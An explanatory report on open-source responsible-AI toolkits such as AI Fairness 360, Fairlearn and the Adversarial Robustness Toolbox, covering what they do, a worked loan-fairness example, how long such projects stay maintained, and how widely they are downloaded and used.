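# Open-source responsible-AI tools released by companies: upkeep, use, abandonment, and lessons for AI safety tools

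## The tools that companies released, and how open-source upkeep works

Responsible-AI tools are programs for checking or improving a machine-learning model's fairness, explainability, robustness, privacy or documentation. Between 2018 and about 2022 IBM, Microsoft and Google released a good number of them as open source, which means that anyone may use, change and share the code. Most of the companies' own examples concern models that sort people or content, such as a model that scores loan applicants or one that flags abusive comments. Nine of the tools recur throughout the history of the field:

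| Tool | Company | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | 2018 | Attack a model on purpose and test defences |
| AI Fairness 360 | IBM | 2018 | Measure bias between groups and reduce it |
| What-If Tool | Google | 2018 | Probe a model's predictions without writing code |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft | 2018 | Measure differences between groups and reduce them |
| InterpretML | Microsoft | 2019 | Build readable models and explain unreadable ones |
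| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | 2019 | Explain data, whole models or single predictions |
| Fairness Indicators | Google | 2019 | Compare error rates across groups on large datasets |
| Model Card Toolkit | Google | 2020 | Help fill in a standard document about a model |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Microsoft | 2021 | Combine fairness, explanation and error analysis |

Fairlearn could be dated to either 2018 or 2020. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) dates the project's start to May 2018, but Microsoft introduced it at its Build conference only in May 2020 (Microsoft, *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities*, 2021).

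### What each tool does

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Fairness Indicators all compare how a model treats different groups of people. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists more than 71 measures of bias in IBM's toolkit and nine algorithms for reducing it. Fairlearn also measures and reduces bias. Its maintainers pair the code with teaching material because they believe that no software can guarantee fairness and that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system. Fairness Indicators only measured bias when it launched. Xu and Doshi (2019), in *Fairness Indicators*, give the example of a comment filter that keeps marking harmless posts from certain groups as toxic. An overall accuracy figure can hide this, so the tool computes false-positive and false-negative rates for each group, with confidence intervals.

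Explanation tools address a different complaint, that nobody can tell why a model made a particular decision. The most useful explanation depends on who needs it. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rejected loan applicant wants the reasons and a way to reverse the decision, while a regulator wants to understand the whole system. IBM's toolkit therefore includes ten methods. One of them learns short rules. On data about home-equity credit lines, it produced a model with two rules of three conditions each that was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

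InterpretML has a similar range, from "glassbox" models, which people can read directly, to "blackbox" methods, which explain an existing model from outside (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019). Its own glassbox model learns a separate curve for each feature, such as age or income, and adds up their contributions, along with those of some pairs of features. A user can therefore plot how much age alone raised or lowered a prediction.

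Google's What-If Tool lets users learn about a model by changing its inputs. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) demonstrates it on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted with 73% confidence that one person did. The tool then found the most similar person for whom the model predicted the opposite, and the two differed only in occupation and slightly in age. Users do all of this by clicking in the visual front end of TensorFlow, Google's framework (a large library for building and running models).

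The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a security tool. Nicolae and Sinn (2018), in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, show a photograph of a giant panda that a model classifies as a capuchin monkey because an attacker has added noise too faint to see. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* calls this evasion and lists three other threats the software covers: poisoning the training data, extracting a copy of the model through repeated queries, and inferring private facts about the training data.

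The remaining two tools are Google's Model Card Toolkit, which helps developers document models, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, which combines several functions for convenience. A model card is a structured document about a model's origin, performance and limits. Google's toolkit fills in the performance figures and data distributions automatically, and the developer adds the intended uses and ethical considerations (Fang and Miao, 2020, *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*). Nushi, Sameki and Sharma (2021), in *Demo*, argue for combining functions in Microsoft's toolbox because fairness, explainability and errors are related, so someone fixing a model may need tools for several of them at once.

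### A loan model as an example

Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. It approves 60 from group A and 42 from group B. The share approved, called the *selection rate*, is 0.60 for group A and 0.42 for group B.

To run a check in Fairlearn, the user supplies three columns of data: the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group. The software splits the rows by group, computes the chosen measure within each group, and compares the results as a difference or a ratio:

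- difference: 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points
- ratio: 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Equal selection rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. In AI Fairness 360, the difference is called "statistical parity difference" and the ratio is called "disparate impact". "Disparate impact" comes from US discrimination law. Fairlearn's maintainers keep such terms out of their documentation because a ratio of 0.70 describes a model's output and is not a legal finding.

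The 18-point gap in selection rates also does not show whether the model is unfair. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 42 in group B would have repaid, and that the model approved exactly those people. Another measure in IBM's toolkit, the "equal opportunity difference", compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid. Here it is zero, because all of them got loans. Now suppose that 60 people in each group would have repaid, and that the model approved all 60 in group A but only 42 of the 60 in group B. The gap in selection rates is 18 points in both cases, but the equal opportunity difference is now 30 points (100% against 70%).

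The tools can also change the outcome. One of Fairlearn's algorithms takes a finished model and picks a separate approval threshold for each group, so the bank could lower group B's threshold until 60 people pass. If only 42 people in group B would repay, at least 18 of those 60 loans would go bad. A person, not the software, has to choose between these measures. Xu and Doshi also warn that good figures for every group do not prove that a system is fair.

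### How open-source upkeep works

The code for each of these tools is stored in a *repository*, an online folder that also holds the project's history and its *issues*, the problems and suggestions that users have reported. Most of the repositories are on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns. Each recorded change to the code is a *commit*. The *maintainers* are the people who can accept changes and publish new versions. At first, they are usually employees of the company that released the tool.

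An outsider who wants to improve a tool normally makes a *fork*, which GitHub defines as a personal copy of another user's repository. The outsider edits the copy and then opens a *pull request*, a proposal that the maintainers can accept or reject. Bellamy and colleagues report that within days of AI Fairness 360's release, a fairness researcher asked to contribute his group's algorithm and remarked on how easy the code was to follow, though they add that one user is not enough to generalise from. Outside contributions save the maintainers some coding, but the maintainers must review and test each one and answer questions about it later.

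Most users get an accepted change only when the maintainers publish a *release*, a numbered version for people to install. A repository can therefore have recent commits while its users still run a version that is years old.

Finished software still needs maintainers mainly because changes in its *dependencies*, the other packages it needs to run, can break it. InterpretML depends on several, including scikit-learn for machine learning, plotly for charts, and the explanation packages lime and shap. The list can also grow. The first version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supported two frameworks, TensorFlow and Keras. The technical paper *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists nine machine-learning libraries that the toolbox works with. Each library has its own developers and timetable, and a change in any of them can break part of the toolbox even if nobody has touched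 the toolbox's code.

However, nobody has to do that work. The tools in the table whose papers or project pages state a licence use either the MIT licence (Fairlearn, InterpretML, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) or the Apache License 2.0 (AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360, the Model Card Toolkit). Both are permissive. Arya and colleagues note that the Apache terms allow free commercial use and the distribution of modified versions, so a bank can build the code into its own systems without asking IBM. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* also supplies the software "AS IS", without warranties of any kind, and a company can stop fixing bugs the day after a release without breaching it.

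Maintenance can stop with or without an announcement. A repository is *active* if it has had a commit in the last six months, and *inactive* otherwise. Researchers vary this test slightly. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, also looked at pull requests and resolved issues, and found only 20 of 62 fairness repositories actively maintained. An inactive repository can look normal and still accept bug reports, so users may wait a long time before they realise no one will answer.

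An *archived* repository is one that its owner has set to read-only. GitHub's *Archiving repositories* describes this as a way to indicate that a project is no longer actively maintained. Nobody can add issues or commits unless the owner reverses the decision. The repository index Ecosyste.ms lists the Model Card Toolkit as archived, created in July 2020 and last changed in July 2023. For users, archiving is arguably better than an end to maintenance without notice. DSACMS's *Archiving Repositories*, a guide for US federal software projects, describes archiving as a clear message to present and future users, not a failure. An archived tool can still be useful, since someone with an old model and the old versions of the dependencies may be able to run it for years.

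Anyone can also fork an archived repository and continue developing it. The fork copies the code but does not bring along the people who understood it, and existing users will keep installing the original until they hear of the new version and decide to trust it.

### What the companies offered

The companies stated larger ambitions for their tools in the launch texts than in the licences. Xu and Doshi subtitled their post on Fairness Indicators "Scalable Infrastructure for Fair ML Systems". In VentureBeat's *IBM Research launches explainable AI toolkit*, IBM's Saska Mojsilovic linked the release of AI Explainability 360 to the company's wider role: "we create infrastructure for a good part of this world". Microsoft presented Fairlearn and InterpretML to its cloud customers alongside audit trails and other ways to hold people accountable for a model. TensorFlow's *Model Card Toolkit*, the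 project page for Google's toolkit, lists "effective public oversight and accountability" among the uses of model cards.

This kind of accountability takes time, since an auditor may need to repeat a bias test on next year's model, and a regulator may want to check an explanation long after the decision it concerns. Yet the launch posts for AI Fairness 360, the What-If Tool, Fairness Indicators and the Model Card Toolkit name no period of support. Some acknowledge that the software was provisional. Google released Fairness Indicators as a beta version, and IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* says that the team built the toolkit as a summer project and hoped it would become "the hub of a flourishing community". Upkeep therefore depended largely on whether such communities formed and whether the companies kept paying their own staff in the meantime. Control of some tools later changed: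 Fairlearn moved to independent governance in 2021, and IBM transferred the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and AI Explainability 360 to a Linux Foundation body.

Organisations built these tools into their work, so it matters what became of them and why. The answers are also relevant to a newer group of programs, which this report calls *safety tools*. These include interpretability libraries, which researchers use to study the internal activity of language models, and evaluation tools, which they use to test the behaviour and risks of frontier models, the most capable current systems. Safety tools also depend on maintainers, other people's packages and funding, and it is not yet clear whether they will last longer than the earlier tools.

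## How many of the tools are still maintained

About a third of open-source fairness tools, and fewer than a fifth of robustness tools, were still active when researchers last counted them. Both figures come from repository mining, which means searching GitHub for projects of one kind and downloading their records of commits, issues and pull requests. The samples include tools from universities, smaller companies and individual programmers as well as from IBM, Microsoft and Google. Neither sample was meant to cover explanation tools such as InterpretML.

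| | Fairness tools | Robustness tools |
|---|---|---|
| Study published | May 2025 | August 2026 |
| Tools in the sample | about 60 | 28 |
| Active | 32.2% | 17.9% (5 tools) |
| Inactive | 62.7% | 78.6% (22 tools) |
| Archived | 5.1% | 3.6% (1 tool) |

### Fairness tools

For *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) started with toolkits from an earlier catalogue. They collected search terms from those toolkits' pages, such as "bias mitigation" and the line of code that loads Fairlearn, and examined the top ten GitHub results for each term. According to Mim, the catalogue held 14 toolkits and the search added 48.

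The researchers used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify which fairness tools were active. They trained it on 1,003 other repositories. It used up to twelve features of each repository, such as commits, contributors, closed issues and the longest gap between commits, measured over the previous two years.

*Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (Coelho, Valente and colleagues, 2020) supplied the labelled examples, which came from the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (GitHub's version of likes). The active examples had all published a release within the past month, while the unmaintained ones had been archived or publicly abandoned by their developers. The median active example had 4,078 stars and 2,136 commits. A university group's small fairness tool, with a handful of commits a year, is very different from the active examples even if someone still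 maintains it. The classifier may therefore have labelled some maintained tools inactive. Mim and colleagues do not report checking with the tools' maintainers.

The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes of 50, 61 and 62 tools. The published percentages fit none of these, but they do fit 59 tools, with 19 active, 37 inactive and 3 archived. The statistical tests compare 20 active tools with 36 inactive ones, so one tool seems to be counted as inactive in the percentages but active in the tests. This hardly affects the headline share of active tools, since 19 of 59, 20 of 59 and the 20 of 62 in Mim's later survey all come to between 32% and 34%.

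Mim and colleagues also write that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within their first three years. This claim has much less support, because it appears in the abstract and the paper gives no survival curve or count to back it up. The body of the paper describes measuring each project's lifespan from its first commit to its last. On that measure, an active tool started a year ago and a tool abandoned after a year both have a lifespan of one year. Unless the researchers separated the two cases, the 53% could include young tools that were still active.

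### Robustness tools

The study of robustness tools used a simpler rule, which anyone with the commit dates can repeat. It counted a tool as active if its main branch had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The study covered 28 tools, 11 from an earlier comparison and 17 from a GitHub search. The search used 43 terms and found 334 more candidates, of which 317 were excluded, mostly tutorials, duplicates and code written for a single paper.

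Five tools passed: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and Intel's LLMart. The one archived tool was PromptBench, a Microsoft library for evaluating large language models, including their robustness to altered prompts. Its first commit was in 2023 and its last in 2024, and in both years it gained more stars than any other tool in the sample.

The 180-day limit affects the result somewhat. Six of the 22 inactive tools received their last commit in 2025, but before late July. With a one-year limit, as many as 11 of the 28 tools might have counted as active. But 12 of the other 16 inactive tools received their last commit in 2023 or earlier, well outside either limit.

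### How long a tool stays active

A count of maintained tools on one day does not show how long a tool usually lasts, because the sample mixes projects from 2016 with projects from 2025. Averaging the lifespans of the tools that are no longer maintained would leave out the long-lived ones that still are. Using the present age of the surviving tools as their lifespan would understate it, since many of them will be maintained for years to come.

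Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Statisticians call such cases *censored*: the researcher knows that the patient, or the tool, lasted at least this long, but not how much longer it will last. The Kaplan–Meier estimate makes use of that partial knowledge. It multiplies together the shares of tools that came through each age at which some tool stopped:

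S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a tool became inactive

Here S(t) is the estimated probability that a tool is still active at age t, d is the number of tools that became inactive at a given age, and n is the number that were active and under observation just before that age.

In a hypothetical set of six projects, three become inactive, at ages 1, 2 and 3. The other three are still active when researchers last check them, at ages 2.5, 4 and 5.

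| Age in years | Under observation (n) | Become inactive (d) | 1 − d/n | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 |

Only three projects remain under observation at age 3, because one was still maintained when last observed at age 2.5. Counting that project as a failure would give a three-year survival rate of 2 in 6 (0.33), while counting it as a survivor would give 3 in 6 (0.50). The Kaplan–Meier estimate falls between the two, on the assumption that the missing project was as likely to survive as those still under observation. The median survival time in this example is three years, the age at which S first drops to 0.5 or below.

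The robustness study applied the method to 27 tools, of which 22 had become inactive and 5 were censored, meaning they were still active when last observed. It left out PromptBench, which had been archived, because archiving is an owner's decision and not just a gap in the commits. The study counted a tool as inactive from 180 days after its last commit. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The estimated probability of still being active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five. Two tools became inactive within their first year, and between them one active tool was censored because it was too young to be followed further, so the one-year figure is 26/27 × 24/25 = 0.9244.

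The same paper also gives a median of 2.89 years, with 85.7% of tools active after one year and 25.5% after five. This median is 180 days shorter than the other one, 40.63 months, probably because the lower figures count a tool as ended at its last commit, rather than six months later, when it met the definition of inactive. The higher figures match the method the paper describes, and its conclusion repeats them. By either measure, half of the tools had stopped by the age of three and a half.

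### Other software on GitHub

Most software on GitHub does not last long either. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects*, followed 1,127 repositories created in 2016, all packages or plugins for four widely used programming platforms. Many died in their first year, and the chance of surviving more than five years was below 50%.

For comparison, Coelho and colleagues found that 16% of 2,927 popular projects active in November 2017 had become unmaintained a year later. If the same share of the remaining projects stopped being maintained every year, 42% would still be maintained after five years.

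The 30% rate for robustness tools is lower than both figures, but with only 27 tools, chance alone could explain the gap. Treating them as a random sample gives a margin of error of at least 17 points in either direction, so the true five-year rate could be from about 13% to 48%.

The robustness tools look far worse in a third comparison, with repositories for the Robot Operating System, a common base for robotics software. *The Walking Packages*, by Freitas, Phifer and Fronchetti, studied 810 of these repositories and found 77.1% still active after five years. However, it used a more lenient definition, counting a repository as active as long as anybody opened an issue or left a comment, even if nobody changed the code. It also drew its sample from packages listed for versions of the system that were still supported, and excluded archived repositories, so it missed many dead projects.

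Freitas and colleagues also give the five-year survival rate in Ait's study as 73%, which contradicts the "less than 50%" in that study's own abstract. If 73% of ordinary projects survive, robustness tools do much worse than ordinary software, but if the rate is a little under 50%, nobody can tell yet whether they do worse.

Even a real gap would not prove that companies and universities neglect responsible AI in particular. Twenty of the 28 robustness tools have an associated research paper, so their upkeep may follow patterns seen in scientific software. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 18,247 scientific projects with similar non-scientific ones and found that the scientific projects lasted longer. Among the scientific projects, however, those in computer science lasted the shortest time, and those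 that relied on more outside packages tended to be abandoned sooner. Both patterns could apply to robustness tools, since they are computer science projects and many have to work with several machine-learning frameworks.

Security software may be especially likely to be abandoned. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) cites a 2010 study by Samoladas and colleagues in which security programs, together with games and entertainment, had the lowest chance of survival. The 2010 study long predates toolkits for attacking neural networks.

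For fairness tools the comparison is not possible at all, because there is no survival curve to set beside the others.

### Companies and universities

One would expect company tools to last longer than university tools, because a company can pay people to maintain a tool after its paper is published, while a doctoral student graduates and leaves. The robustness data give some support for this. In the study's table, 2 of the 7 industry tools were active (29%), compared with 3 of the 20 university tools (15%). But if LLMart had missed the 180-day limit, the industry share would have been 1 in 7 (14%), about the same as the university share.

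The classification is also uncertain. The study's text gives the industry share as 17.85%, which is 5 of the 28 tools, not 7. The researchers treat the comparison by origin as purely descriptive.

Tools from well-known companies were not always maintained. Four of the 28 robustness tools came from IBM or Microsoft, and only one of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, was active. IBM had given it to a foundation in 2020. Microsoft's Counterfit and IBM's URET were inactive, and PromptBench was archived.

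Among the fairness tools, 43% came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals. Mim and colleagues found the steadiest activity in projects from industry and other non-academic organisations. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for example, accepted 637 pull requests in 2022. Mim and colleagues do not report what share of each group was active, so their finding cannot be compared with the 29% and 15% for robustness tools. They also note that some university and individual projects stayed stable, and suspect that reputation is only part of the explanation.

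The larger studies mostly separate organisation accounts from individual ones. This is a poor measure of company backing, since university laboratories and volunteer groups can also have organisation accounts. Freitas and colleagues found that repositories owned by organisations had half the risk of becoming inactive.

Coelho and colleagues called the difference in survival between projects owned by organisations and those owned by individuals negligible, but they compared only projects that their classifier had already labelled unmaintained. Among these, 60% of organisation-owned projects were still going after four years, against 53% of individually owned ones. The comparison left out every project that was still running, and those may be where organisations make a difference. In the examples used to train the classifier, organisations owned 74% of the active projects and only 37% of the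 unmaintained ones. Those examples were not a random sample either, so the size of the advantage remains unclear.

Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that newer projects with participants from universities tended to be shorter-lived, while projects with participants from government tended to last longer. All of this is consistent with company tools lasting longer than academic ones, but nobody has yet measured that difference in a large enough sample of responsible-AI tools to confirm it.

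### Fame and upkeep

CleverHans, a library of attacks on machine-learning models, has 6,402 stars, more than any other tool in the robustness study. It also has 1,400 forks, and 108 people have contributed code to it. Its last commit was in 2023, but 288 people starred it in 2024 and 221 in 2025.

Nine of the 28 robustness tools have more than 1,000 stars, and only one of those nine, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, was active. The other four active tools have between 25 and 242 stars. CleverHans has the most stars but was not active. A star stays in place until the user removes it, so the total mostly reflects how much attention a project has attracted over its whole life.

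Popularity may even make a project more likely to become inactive. Kaushik and Chahal (2026), in *Social Popularity of GitHub Projects*, analysed more than 73,000 repositories and found that contributors mattered most for survival, while excessive attention was associated with a higher risk of inactivity. The risk was higher still when a popular project was also easy to get into, with readable code and good documentation. A plausible reason is that newcomers may bring more questions, bug reports and pull requests than a project with few contributors can handle. This association does not show that CleverHans or PromptBench stopped because of their popularity.

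Studies almost always find that projects with more contributors are more likely to survive. In the robotics study, 40.4% of repositories with three or fewer contributors were active after five years, compared with 99.5% of those with more than 18. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* cites a finding by Samoladas and colleagues that survivability rises by 15.8% with each added developer. The link is easy to overrate, though, because some of it must come from longer-lived projects having more time to attract contributors.

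The two studies of responsible-AI tools compare active and inactive tools in a partly circular way. Active fairness tools had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, the clearest difference between the two groups, but the classifier that labelled tools active or inactive used the number of contributors as one of its features. Active robustness tools had a median of seven contributors over two years and inactive ones a median of zero. That difference is nearly true by definition, because a repository without commits has nobody making them.

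### Latest releases

Users install releases, so the date of the latest one is often more useful to them than the date of the latest commit. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* lists the latest releases of six fairness toolkits as of June 2026:

| Toolkit | Latest release | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Model Analysis (Fairness Indicators) | 0.52.0 | 12 June 2026 |
| Fairlearn | 0.14.0 | 8 June 2026 |
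| Aequitas | 1.1.0 | 3 February 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 0.6.1 | 8 April 2024 |
| Seldonian Toolkit (Engine) | alpha | 30 September 2022 |
| What-If Tool | 1.8.1 | 12 October 2021 |

Fairlearn's maintainers made this list to compare their software with the alternatives on several points, including whether each tool is still maintained. They have an interest in the result, but the dates are public.

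Half of the toolkits had published a release in 2026. The What-If Tool had gone more than four and a half years without a release. The top entry, Google's TensorFlow Model Analysis, is a broader package for evaluating models, so a new version shows that Google still maintains the package but is little evidence of whether anyone is still improving the fairness features.

A tool can keep receiving commits long after its last release, as AI Fairness 360 has. Mim and colleagues discuss it among the active projects in their 2025 paper, but by June 2026 it had gone more than two years without a new release.

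### What commit dates miss

Some software stops being updated because it is finished. Coelho and colleagues wrote to the developers of projects that their classifier had labelled unmaintained, and added some projects that had been declared dead on their own pages. By their count, the label was right for 103 of 129 projects, or 80%. But the developers of 54 of those 103 considered their project complete ("It's just complete, at least for now", one wrote) and were still willing to fix important bugs. Excluding these finished projects, 49 of the 129, or 38%, had been abandoned or had stalled. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that a finished project may be less risky to use than an abandoned one.

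Neither study asked the maintainers, so it is unknown how many responsible-AI tools are finished in this sense. A small program that computes the difference between two groups' selection rates could be complete, because that calculation will not change. A library of attacks is harder to finish, since researchers keep inventing new attacks and a model that withstands only the old ones may not be secure. Both kinds of program still need some work whenever the packages they depend on change.

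GitHub also doesn't show private use, such as a bank running a toolkit every week on its own systems. The robustness study notes that its data cannot capture downloads, private copies or use inside companies. It counts an inactive project as abandoned only if its maintainers have archived it or explicitly given it up.

Commit dates can also make a project look healthier than it is. Some repositories receive commits from bots, which are automated accounts that do tasks such as updating a dependency's version number. Under a simple 180-day rule, one such commit is enough for a tool to count as active. Freitas and colleagues therefore classed a month as "zombie" if a repository showed some activity but no commit from a human. After a month of human commits, 11% of the robotics repositories entered a zombie month and 22% showed no activity.

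However, inactive repositories sometimes become active again. After a month with no activity of any kind, 17% of the repositories had a human commit the following month. Most of those pauses were presumably short, and one month without activity is much weaker evidence of abandonment than six. Still, a few of the 22 inactive robustness tools may well have received commits since January 2026.

How quickly maintainers answer users is also not a reliable substitute for commit dates. At the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 903 closed issues took an average of 173 days to resolve. At CleverHans, which was inactive, the average was 80 days. That average covers only issues that were closed, so a user who reports a problem to CleverHans today should not expect an answer in 80 days.

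## How much the tools were used, and by whom

In 2024 Fairlearn had about 158,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 researchers searched GitHub for code that used Fairlearn or any of six similar toolkits, and after filtering they had 20 applied machine-learning projects. These figures are compatible because many downloads are automated and a search of public code misses use in companies' private code.

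### What the public counts measure

Stars and forks mostly show attention, since many people fork a repository just to keep a copy. By both measures, interest in Fairlearn has grown steadily. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) recorded 1,200 stars and 280 forks in early 2022. Fairlearn's GitHub page showed about 1,800 stars and 394 forks in May 2024, and Ecosyste.ms counted 2,110 stars and 464 forks around late 2025.

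Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they count files, not people. Most Python programmers install packages with pip, a program that downloads them from a public store called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Some organisations keep a mirror, a complete copy of the store, for security or in case PyPI is unavailable. Mirrors download every new version automatically, so a package's count jumps on the day of a release, according to PyPI Stats.

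Analysts can filter out the mirrors, but many automated downloads remain. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, pip made 24.3 million of the 26.2 million downloads of one testing package in a month. Many of those may have been automated, because software projects often test each code change on a fresh virtual machine that reinstalls every package. A project that runs such tests 50 times a day would download Fairlearn 1,500 times a month. About 105 such projects would account for Fairlearn's whole count.

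Mirrors also hide use. A bank with its own mirror may download a new version once and install it on a thousand computers.

With those limits, these are download counts for four of the companies' tools:

| Tool | Downloads in a month | Date of the count | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 157,991 | Between December 2023 and October 2024 | 1,800 (May 2024) |
| AI Fairness 360 | about 36,000 | March 2026 | 1,600 (early 2022) |
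| Fairness Indicators | 2,085 | April 2025 | 348 (April 2025) |
| AI Explainability 360 | 873 | May 2024 | 1,539 (May 2024) |

Fairlearn's figure comes from a French government catalogue, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*. The count must date from between December 2023 and 31 October 2024, because the catalogue lists a December 2023 release as the latest and piwheels, another package index, dates the next release to 31 October 2024. The AI Fairness 360 figure is a weekly count of 8,384 from a software vendor's catalogue, Cloudsmith's *aif360*, scaled up to a month. Fairlearn's count is more than four times as high, but the two counts were taken at least 16 months apart, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

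Packages are also available outside PyPI. Anaconda's *aif360* lists 33,200 all-time downloads of AI Fairness 360 through conda, a rival installer. That is roughly equal to one month of the tool's downloads on PyPI.

Stars are a poor guide to downloads. According to Ecosyste.ms' *aix360*, AI Explainability 360 had nearly as many stars as Fairlearn in May 2024, but Fairlearn had about 180 times as many downloads. Some of AI Explainability 360's 873 downloads may not even reflect use. pepy.tech's *infairness* shows between 127 and 177 downloads in a quarter for each of four old versions of a small fairness library. People are unlikely to choose four outdated versions in such similar numbers, so automated copying is the more likely explanation. At that rate, Fairlearn's 20 versions would attract about 1,000 automated downloads a month, less than 1% of its total. For AI Explainability 360, automated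 downloads could be a sizeable share of the 873.

Dependent projects, meaning other software that needs the tool to run, look like firmer evidence because a programmer must have written the tool into the code, but some dependents are tiny. The catalogues list 33 dependent packages for Fairlearn and 14 dependent projects for AI Fairness 360. One package that requires both toolkits, *xplainml*, had 20 downloads in a month, according to PyPI Stats. Many people can also receive a tool through a dependent without choosing it. For example, one of the repositories that use Fairlearn is a starter kit for data-science projects from France Travail, the French public employment service.

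None of these counts covers use inside companies, which is where most loan and hiring models are. For example, we can't tell from the 2,085 downloads of Fairness Indicators how often Google's own teams run it. Surveys can capture some of this use. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360. Auditing AI systems was these people's job, so this high share doesn't represent developers in general.

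### What people built with the toolkits

Cannavale, Voria and colleagues ran the search that ended with 20 projects for their paper *Fairness Set and Forgotten*. They looked for Python files and notebooks that import one of seven toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and found them in 1,096 repositories. Two of the researchers then sorted all the repositories by purpose. The largest group, 275 repositories, contained code for reproducing experiments from research papers. Another 258 held course material, tutorials or university experiments, and 197 had no English description or no purpose the researchers could determine. There were also 115 fairness tools and 84 general machine-learning tools. Only 31 repositories applied or developed a particular model.

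From those 31, the researchers removed six forks of one project, a near-copy of another, a project they had counted twice, and two that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample snippets. That should leave 21 projects, but the paper lists and analyses 20.

Of the 1,096 public repositories that contained a fairness toolkit, 20, or 1.8%, were applied projects. This is not an adoption rate, which would require the number of machine-learning projects that could have used a toolkit. The count of 20 is also too low for calculating one. The search missed calls made under a shortened name, the 197 unclassified repositories may include applied projects, and the 84 general tools may provide fairness checks to their own users. Most importantly, companies seldom publish the models that decide on loans or job applications. Cannavale and colleagues conclude that open-source projects rarely adopt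 the toolkits. The small number of applied projects supports that conclusion, but the percentage is not additional evidence for it.

One of the 20 is kserve, a platform for running models in production, which has 4,099 stars; none of the other 19 has more than two. Ten of them began between September and early December 2024 and received their last commit by 17 December, and two have the same code in their names, which looks like a course code. Some of these "real" projects were probably student coursework.

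The researchers counted 106 calls to fairness toolkits in the latest versions of the projects. Of these, 99 (93.4%) measured or displayed bias, and only seven ran an algorithm to reduce it. Counting calls exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a developer may compute five measures before and after running a single algorithm. The gap is smaller when counted by project, but still only four of the 20 projects used a bias-reducing algorithm at any point in their history.

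The paper's title refers to its finding that code for measuring bias usually arrived early and stayed, while code for reducing bias came one to two years later and was removed sooner. The median lifespans were about 620 days and 140 days, and developers hardly changed the measuring code after adding it. These lifespans are hard to reconcile with the projects' commit histories. By the paper's dates, only kserve has a history longer than 620 days, and the median is about ten weeks. The long lifespans must come mostly from kserve or from pooling dates across projects. The pattern may well be right, but a dozen projects that ended within three months can't show whether developers maintain fairness checks for years.

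Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, ran a similar search in the same month for 13 libraries. They found 1,885 repositories and were left with 204 after removing those that only mentioned a library in a comment, imported it without using it, or used unrelated software of the same name. Of these, 70.6% were for learning or exploration, most often as tutorials on reducing bias, and the other 60 addressed a practical problem.

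The practical projects are the best public evidence of who used the tools outside a classroom. The most common uses were credit approval and monitoring services. Other projects checked for bias in models that predict which HIV patients will stay in care, which Chicago businesses will fail, or which public contracts carry a risk of corruption. One examined police stop-and-search decisions.

Das and colleagues found three times as many practical projects as Cannavale and colleagues, mainly, it seems, because they defined "practical" differently and searched for more libraries. They also removed practical projects with a single contributor, which they treated as private, but kept learning projects by one person. The true share of practical projects among public users is therefore probably above 29%, though learning and research would very likely still be more common. The number of repositories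 using the libraries has risen over the years, but as Das and colleagues point out, so has the number of machine-learning repositories overall. Fairness work may therefore not have become a larger share of machine-learning work.

### What practitioners needed

Fairlearn's founders learned early that they had built something most practitioners didn't need. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research started the package in 2018 to accompany a research paper. The package reduced bias in binary classifiers, models that choose between two answers, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Researchers often studied such classifiers and received the package well.

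Dudík, his colleague Hanna Wallach and their collaborators then tried to bring the work into industry, where they found that reducing bias in binary classifiers was a fairly rare need. Practitioners usually had more basic needs, such as finding out whether a model treated groups differently and which measures suited their field. Many of their models predicted quantities (regression) or ranked people or items instead of classifying them. The project therefore made assessment and worked examples central and extended Fairlearn beyond binary classification.

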